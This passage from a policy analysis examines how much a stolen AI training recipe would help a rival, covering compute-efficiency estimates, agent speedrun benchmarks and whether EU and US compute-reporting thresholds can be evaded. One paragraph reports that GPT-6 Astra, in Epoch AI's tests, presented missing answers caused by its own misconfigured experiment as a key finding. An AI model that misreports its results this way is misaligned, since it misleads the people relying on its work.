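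The developers' own advantages were sometimes large. Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as a baseline group of small developers, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. These figures include the benefits of good datasets and stronger models used as teachers, so a thief with only the recipe wouldn't get the full advantage. Microsoft's figure may also reflect a focus on small models, where experiments take less compute and a given proportional gain is easier to achieve.

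The same regression implies that OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as the small developers, and therefore 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek. This is about as close as public data comes to measuring the gap in methods between a likely target and a well-known competitor. But OpenAI's figure is so uncertain that it is not statistically distinguishable from the baseline. The estimates of OpenAI's training compute also come from outsiders, and the study excludes models that reason at length before answering.

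Efficiency varied greatly within companies too. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model in the data, was less compute-efficient than was typical for OpenAI. A spy seeking the most efficient training recipe might therefore steal the wrong one by targeting the most capable model.

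### What would make the lead longer

Secrecy lengthens a lead because rivals have to rediscover what they can no longer read. Mertens and colleagues infer from the advantages particular to each developer that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. But if every company stopped publishing, each would also lose access to the others' ideas. The yearly rate of progress might then fall as the lead grew, so the value of a theft could rise or fall.

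Using AI systems to research training methods could widen a company's lead faster. If a company's private methods improved 10x in a year while the methods its rival knew improved 3x, the company's advantage would grow by a factor of 3.3. There are early signs that AI is speeding up software work at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, the company's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. But writing code faster doesn't necessarily help a company find better training methods sooner.

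Tadepalli modelled whether AI-run research could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. In the model, this requires AI systems to take over a growing share of research tasks and their running costs to fall fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, which Tadepalli says is not the probability of such an acceleration. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, which also makes the value of a theft hard to estimate. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could slow the research.

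Rivals can also use AI systems to do research. If their systems were nearly as good as the leader's, they might rediscover its methods before a spy could deliver them. The leader's advantage would grow most if it kept its best research systems to itself, but a theft from it would then be worth more.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Better methods help the companies with the most compute as well as those trying to catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of getting more performance for the same spending. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5, partly because hardware had become cheaper. The performance effect is that anyone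 who keeps spending the same amount can train a better model.

In Pilz and colleagues' model, the biggest spenders discover new abilities first and stay ahead while access to older abilities spreads. They lose their advantage only where extra performance stops being useful. The basic version assumes that everyone gets each efficiency improvement at once, but the researchers note that large developers also make proprietary advances, which widen their lead. A rival that steals these advances gets them early, so it can reach an existing ability with less compute or a higher one with the compute it has. The victim can still train a better model if it has more chips.

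Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use this remaining advantage for defence, for example by offering security software that stops attacks by weaker models. Whether that works depends on the ability involved. They warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

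## What a stolen recipe spares a rival and what the rival must still supply

Leading AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of released models. A rival with a stolen recipe could skip much of that work. It would still need chips, data, several months for the run, and skilled people or AI agents to make the recipe work on its own machines.

### The experiments a thief can skip

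Before a final training run, a company tests ideas in smaller runs, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went to final runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
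|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train the models each company released, allowing a quarter's delay between spending and release, and converted the FLOP into money:

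cost = FLOP / (peak speed × share of peak speed reached × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that chips in main training runs reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 per cent and $2, a run of 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. Across both ranges, the cost runs from $12 million to $56 million, so the shares in the table are rough.

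MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40 per cent of its estimated training compute went into one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share would fall to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing services it bought from others, so its true share may be lower. Denain and Wu also point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of all FLOP than of spending.

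At OpenAI's ratio, a rival that could skip everything except the final runs would pay about a tenth of what OpenAI paid. A real thief would save less, because some of OpenAI's other spending went on basic research for later models, and some went on synthetic data that the thief would have to steal or generate again.

A training-compute threshold usually measures the FLOP count of the final run, which skipping experiments doesn't lower. If a stolen recipe saves a rival $100 million in experiments but leaves its final run at 10^26 FLOP, the run is still above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The saving does, however, let a rival with a much smaller budget attempt the run.

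The published cost of a final run can therefore make a rival's task look easier than it is. DeepSeek put the final run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware served many projects, so neither figure is the full cost of V3. But a rival with only $5.6 million couldn't have developed the model from scratch.

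If companies behind the frontier could learn enough from the leaders, they would need fewer experiments and could put more of their compute into final runs. The share of compute that MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of the largest distillation campaign, put into final runs fits that prediction. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three uncertain data points inconclusive. Nobody has shown that MiniMax or Z.ai had a stolen recipe, so their spending indicates at most how much experimentation remains after ordinary copying.

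### How much compute an invention takes

Individual innovations can take little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations that developers used in the main training runs of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it totals the compute for the experiments in the original paper and estimates the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

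The experiments behind the transformer ran on one machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/250,000 of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations, although researchers sometimes needed a lot of hardware to test them. Barnett found that a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total compute equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

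A rival with modest hardware might therefore invent many useful methods itself and so gain less from stealing them. But the catalogue leaves out much of the work that a thief avoids. Published papers rarely report all the failed experiments, and the first paper on a method often doesn't test it at large scale. Suppose researchers test 20 ideas, each requiring the same effort, and only one works. A thief who learns which one can skip the other 19 tests, or 95 per cent of the effort.

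The catalogue also excludes methods from companies that don't publish their recipes, so it can't show how much compute went into developing the methods most worth stealing. Barnett notes that these companies often work at the largest scales and that their innovations could have different requirements. He leaves out post-training as well.

The compute used to develop new methods has grown by about 2.5x a year, excluding innovations that took a negligible amount. If current trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A rival with a few dozen chips would then struggle to find such methods itself, so stealing them would save it more than it does now.

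### Chips, data, engineers and time

Even with a stolen recipe, a rival would need a large data centre to train a frontier model in three months. On the assumptions above, it would take about 52,000 H800s to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. If methods improve tenfold a year, a stolen recipe that was six months ahead would let the rival train an equally capable model with about 16,000.

The recipe also doesn't include the data, so the rival would have to rebuild the collection of web text and obtain expert answers and practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

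The rival must then make the recipe work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights exist only as tacit knowledge in experts' minds, so the stolen files may omit things the victim's engineers do from habit. The rival's chips, network and software may also differ from the victim's. Even if the rival copied every setting correctly, it could fall short of the victim's results because of a small fault in its own software, such as the numerical mismatch that lowered the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

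*RSI Arena* (2026), a test in which AI agents choose the data and methods for post-training a model, involved another such problem. The base model's developers had never trained the marker that ends an answer, so every agent had to train the model to stop. A recipe written for a different base model might omit this step because the victim never needed it.

Epoch AI assumes that even a rival that instantly understood a leader's new methods would need about three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. If debugging took another three months, a recipe that was six months ahead when it leaked would offer nothing new by the time the rival's model was ready.

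A rival that can't complete a full frontier training run may still use part of the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a thief could use a stolen insight to close one gap in its abilities. They think post-training methods deserve special attention because small teams, or even individuals, could apply them cheaply to base models that anyone can download. Such a team would need far fewer chips than a developer training from scratch, but the base model would limit how capable the result could be.

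### How far the general idea goes

Two well-known cases show what capable researchers can do when they know roughly how a rival's system works but don't have the recipe. AlphaFold 2 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. They knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, including its use of attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. They didn't know the exact architecture, loss functions or training methods, which DeepMind published only on the day RoseTTAFold came out.

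According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90 per cent on a measure of how closely predicted shapes matched the real ones. RoseTTAFold also used less compute, an estimated 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP compared with 3 × 10^21, so the missing details may explain only part of the gap in accuracy. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still more compute-efficient overall. If so, the unpublished details saved some compute, but nobody has measured how much.

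Rivals also reproduced reasoning models quickly. Several laboratories followed within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first such model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. It has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than these intervals suggest.

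A thief who stole the idea behind o1 before its release would have lost much of the advantage once OpenAI announced the model, though the exact training methods would have stayed useful for longer. DeepSeek's low compute figure doesn't show how much compute it saved by copying, because DeepSeek also developed efficient methods of its own.

Both cases show that an expert team can get far with an outline. They are weaker evidence that a buyer of stolen methods who has chips but few experienced engineers could do the same.

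### Giving AI agents the instructions

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the thief's problem. It gave AI agents descriptions of known training improvements and measured how much of the benefit the agents could reproduce.

The improvements come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. For each of 19 successive records, an agent received the code from the previous record and tried to match the new one. Some agents got no hints. Others received pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of the program), a prose description, a short imitation research paper, or a combination of these.

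Zhao and colleagues scored each attempt by the fraction of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was ten minutes, the new record eight and the agent's time nine, the agent recovered half of the improvement. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20 per cent on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 per cent with pseudocode and up to 46 per cent with all three kinds of hint. With only a description in words, it recovered between 16 and 26 per cent, depending on how the researchers organised its search.

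The form in which a method leaks may therefore matter a great deal. An employee who explains an idea over dinner passes on something like the description in words, while a stolen file may contain pseudocode or the code itself. Dean's estimate that a kilobyte could carry a valuable secret doesn't cover how much of its value the recipient could recover. More information didn't always help, either. DeepSeek-R1 usually did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it wrote faulty code when it attempted the more complicated changes.

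The agents did much worse when they had to build on their own work. In this test, o3-mini got all three kinds of hint and started each task from the code it had produced in the previous task. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. A full training recipe combines many changes, so a thief relying on such an agent would have got little beyond the first few steps.

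These agents used models from early 2025 or before, so the results understate what current agents can do. The results also don't translate directly into training compute, because the test measures time and some of the improvements speed up the chips' work without reducing FLOP.

Agents in 2026 have done much better on related tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had solved nearly all of the test fifteen months later. A rival that stole working code and data would face a similar task, although repeating a published experiment is much easier than adapting a frontier recipe to a new cluster.

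In the newest speedrun experiments, agents look for improvements themselves. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports several days of autonomous research in which agents tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a model with 124 million parameters. If each step uses the same number of tokens, fewer steps mean less training compute, so this target is closer to what a compute threshold measures. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ran about 90 screening experiments and produced 19 validated records. Each record was averaged over eight training runs to reduce the effect of chance.

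*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses one model to outline changes to the speedrun code and a frontier model to turn them into working code. A thief could use a stolen outline in place of the first model's. In the paper's example, the changes include a faster low-level program for the chips and a gentler start to the learning rate, so the second model has to handle both hardware and training.

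### Whether copying can make up for a tenfold gap

Many followers have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI concluded that companies in that position probably couldn't compete at the frontier by replicating the leaders' innovations.

Epoch AI's main reason is that copying works in both directions. Researchers move between leading companies and smaller ones, and the leaders read their competitors' papers. If a new method makes everyone equally efficient, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Epoch AI also expects the leaders to find more new methods, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. It estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

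Evidence from other industries loosely supports this. Epoch AI cites an economics paper that found that when companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. Epoch AI accepts that market value isn't directly comparable with compute efficiency.

The argument about copying in both directions is much weaker for theft. A company that steals a private recipe doesn't have to reveal anything in return, so only the thief gains. Theft can also supply the exact settings that a follower would otherwise have to find by experiment. Epoch AI's point about delay still applies, and large clusters still benefit more from methods whose gains grow with scale.

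A large compute gap is also hard to overcome. If a complete theft from a victim with a lead of three to six months cut training compute by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2, a rival with a tenth of the victim's compute would still need 3 to 8 times as much compute as it had. Distillation might make up some of the shortfall. Stolen methods alone would close the gap only if the victim had a much longer lead or had made an unusually large discovery. Epoch AI doesn't rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

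Epoch AI asked about competition at the frontier, but a thief may have an easier goal. If a rival only wants to match last year's best models, a threefold saving could make its smaller cluster sufficient.

### AI agents as engineers

If AI agents can do the engineering, a rival with chips and a stolen recipe needs fewer skilled people. The strongest evidence that agents can do it comes from the companies building them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research its own models perform. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26 per cent of that work in August 2026.

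IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude investigate how much of each kind of work AI was doing. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Work counted as "led" by AI if the AI could do most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. The share of work Claude led had been below 1 per cent in February. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Because Claude made the ratings, systematic errors in its judgement could affect the whole index.

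Claude has also become better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic compared its choices with human researchers' choices at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researchers' judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The speed estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models.

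Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that even facts about its research process would help competitors, though outsiders can't check how much they would help. The redactions also covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

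A thief probably wouldn't get the same acceleration, because Anthropic's researchers can use unreleased models and have a great deal of compute to run them on. They also know the company's systems and can correct an agent that goes wrong.

Tests outside the companies show why that supervision still matters. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Only a score of 100 would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for employees either.

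In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent that made a similar mistake while adapting a stolen recipe might conclude that a good method didn't work, or approve a faulty setting for a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

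But Epoch AI's tasks include graphic design and research planning, and the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Much of a thief's work is also clearly defined. The recipe already contains many of the decisions that require judgement, and the agent can check its code by seeing whether the loss falls as expected. Agents can therefore supply the engineering that the recipe doesn't include, while relying on it for the research judgement they often lack.

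Nobody has publicly tested that combination at frontier scale. The speedrun experiments use a tiny model. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve a model by selecting its training data, allows at most 15 million tokens in each of five rounds. Olmo 3's main run used more than 70,000 times the five-round total. None of these tests requires an agent to keep thousands of chips working together for months, recover from hardware failures or notice early that a large run is going wrong.

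AI agents will probably make the most difference to groups that have some chips but few experts. A large state programme can already recruit engineers, whereas a small group might previously have been unable to use a stolen recipe at all. The small group wouldn't need access to an American company's model, since Chinese models such as Kimi K3 can already run training experiments for days, but it would still need enough chips for the final training run.

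## When a frontier-class run falls below the legal reporting thresholds

A rival that trains a model with a stolen recipe may still have to report it to a regulator. That depends largely on whether the training run exceeds 10^25 FLOP in the European Union or 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. A plausible theft would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.3 to 3.2, so it would bring a run below either threshold only if the run would otherwise have used at most about three times that amount. But some very capable models already fall below the European threshold, and nobody has shown that their developers stole training methods.

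### What each law counts and requires

Under the EU's AI Act, the model developers with the heaviest duties are those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

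The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should count the compute used for post-training and for generating any synthetic data that isn't public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. Suppose a rival collected 400 billion tokens of answers, the highest estimate for the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported, from a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the answers would add 4 × 10^23 FLOP to the rival's total, or 4 per cent of the threshold. Under the guidelines, the rival wouldn't have to count the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

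The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of any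 assessments of risks from internal use of their models. Only these large developers can be fined under the law, up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report a training run in advance or disclose its FLOP count. Large developers must explain how they secure unreleased weights, but the law has no equivalent requirement for training methods.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended bill from the New York State Senate also sets a compute threshold of 10^26 and counts compute from later modifications. Developers must file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents, and the largest have the most duties, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)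 notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can add rules.

An earlier State Senate version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate category for distilled models, which could have covered a cheap model that got its abilities from an expensive one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version instead follows California's definition of covered models.

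The federal government had a 10^26 threshold before either state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models above it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) noted that no known model had yet crossed the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

State thresholds may not last either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order from President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

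### How large a saving would be enough

If a rival would need compute C with the methods it already knows, stolen methods bring its training run below a threshold T only if they cut compute by a factor of more than C/T. Outsiders rarely know C, but the compute the original developer used is a reasonable substitute if the rival has since caught up with the methods the developer used at the time. The savings from theft then come from methods the developer discovered after training that model. To match a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the rival would need to cut compute by more than a factor of 2 to stay below 10^26 FLOP, and by more than a factor of 20 to stay below 10^25.

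Leading companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, so current figures are estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that the largest run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It also cites evidence that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. If that growth continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 3 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, fits the trend.

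| Model to match | Compute, C (FLOP) | Saving needed to pass under 10^26 | Saving needed to pass under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 (speculative estimate) | 4 × 10^25 | Already below | 4 |
| Illustrative model | 2 × 10^26 | 2 | 20 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 5 | 50 |
| Largest run at the end of 2026 (trend) | 4 × 10^27 | 40 | 400 |

At best, the 1.3-fold to 3.2-fold saving would bring a run of up to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP under the American thresholds, or a run of up to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP under the European threshold. Aschenbrenner's tenfold saving would raise those limits to 10^27 and 10^26 FLOP. Even with that saving, a run as large as the largest at the end of 2026 would stay above the American and European thresholds.

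A saving at the bottom of the range is no larger than the error the Commission allows in compute estimates. Estimates may be off by 30 per cent, so a developer that used almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could report just under 10^25 in good faith.

Ordinary progress in training methods will eventually bring the compute needed to match any given model below the thresholds. If the best methods improve tenfold a year, a developer that has them could match a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model with less than 10^26 FLOP after about four months, and with less than 10^25 after about 16 months. If they improve threefold a year, it would take about eight months to reach the first point and 33 months to reach the second. A rival whose methods are six months behind would reach each point six months later.

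Stealing the leader's methods removes that delay, except for the time the rival needs to make them work. In this simple model, the gap in the law would have opened anyway, and theft opens it a few months sooner, before regulators have seen a published result that might prompt them to change the threshold.

### Capable models that are already below

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

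6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same text, six times the EU threshold. It would probably also have performed better, so the comparison overstates how much compute the mixture-of-experts design saved. Still, a well-known design choice can determine whether a model falls above or below the EU threshold.

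DeepSeek also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which its chips process faster than 16-bit ones. This doesn't change the legal count, because the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

Several large Chinese models from 2025 are in the same range. The table applies the rule of thumb to their developers' published figures and leaves out most post-training, which would raise the totals.

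| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Main run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3. R1 has similar abilities to OpenAI's o1 and was released within months of it. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, R1 took about a tenth of o1's compute, and R1 falls below the EU threshold while o1 exceeds it.

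None of this is evidence of theft. DeepSeek invented some of its own efficient methods, including one that compresses the model's working memory of the text it is reading and another that removes the need for an extra model during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suggests that companies short of compute have more reason to try risky new methods, whereas a company with a very expensive run may prefer methods it already trusts. Not all Chinese companies train efficiently. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was inefficient for its size, as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably were.

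Distillation, a smaller model or a narrower set of skills can also explain a low FLOP count. A regulator who suspected theft whenever a model was trained with surprisingly little compute would mostly investigate developers who had saved compute through their own skill.

### Who would benefit from staying below

The AI Act covers models that developers place on the EU market. A foreign government that trained a model for its own intelligence service would not have to report it to the EU, however large the training run, and California would have little power to fine that government.

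The EU's rules cover developers from any country that offer a model to Europeans, whether as an online service or a download. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies that do business in New York and develop foundation models to check whether the law covers them. The companies most likely to gain from a stolen method are therefore Western developers that got it through a new employee and foreign developers with customers in these markets.

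A company that gives its models away has an extra reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission exempts developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork and, if they are based abroad, from appointing a representative in the EU. Those exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

A company that uses stolen training methods to keep a frontier-class run below the reporting threshold can report its compute accurately and pass an inspection. A dishonest company could instead underreport a larger run, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report. But that lie leaves evidence in invoices and electricity bills, and employees know the truth.

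### Two ways for a filter to fail

The compute threshold that Heim and Koessler defend as a first filter can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The first error mostly causes some unnecessary paperwork, because a developer can argue to the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees.

Stolen methods cause the second problem, and nobody has a reason to study a model that never reached the threshold. This is the hardest part of Sara Hooker's criticism to answer. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her complaint that thresholds ignore improvements that add nothing to the training compute count. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that developers have an incentive to stay below the threshold without making their models less dangerous.

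Public techniques can reduce training compute at least as much as stolen methods would. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model to train a new one can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again saves 20 to 76 per cent. They also estimate that letting a smaller model use 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute.

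Even so, Hooker's objection doesn't give regulators a better test to use before training begins. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced the same difficulty. When he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on its actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold.

### Moving the threshold

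The simplest response to training that needs less compute is to lower the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements as one example of a reason to do so. To offset a 3.2-fold reduction in compute, the Commission would have to lower the threshold from 10^25 to about 3.1 × 10^24. The new threshold would cover the main training runs of DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, but Kimi K2's would fall just below it.

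*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports, however, that France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. A rival planning a 2 × 10^26 FLOP run would then need to cut its compute by a factor of 2 instead of 20, so the change would help it as much as a tenfold improvement in its methods.

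By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

The case for raising the threshold depends on how many models will soon exceed it. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. To forecast how those numbers will grow, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, estimated the share used to train released models, and divided that share among training runs of different sizes. They assumed that total compute would grow about fourfold a year and that the distribution of run sizes seen from 2017 to 2023 would continue.

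| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Some of these models would not fall under the law because their developers will never offer them in the EU or the United States. But the dataset omits many less prominent models, so the true totals could be higher. Either way, a fixed threshold can cover more models every year and still miss the efficient ones. Raising it reduces the number of models regulators must examine but allows a larger number of capable models to fall below it.

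Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plausibly examine. But the threshold would rise about four- to fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability would fall, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10. Even without theft, a run 12 to 50 times below the new threshold could therefore match a model that was at the threshold a year earlier.

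Regulators could also keep the threshold and adjust how they count a run's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for up to about a tenfold saving in compute when a developer reuses an existing model. This works for techniques that regulators know about, but they can't adjust for a method that its inventor has kept secret and a thief has no reason to disclose.

An early draft of SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks. Better training methods, stolen or not, would not have exempted a model, because the draft compared its performance with what 2024 methods could achieve with that much compute. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and those predictions are much easier to dispute than a FLOP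 count. Lawmakers replaced the clause before passing the bill.

### Designating models by capability

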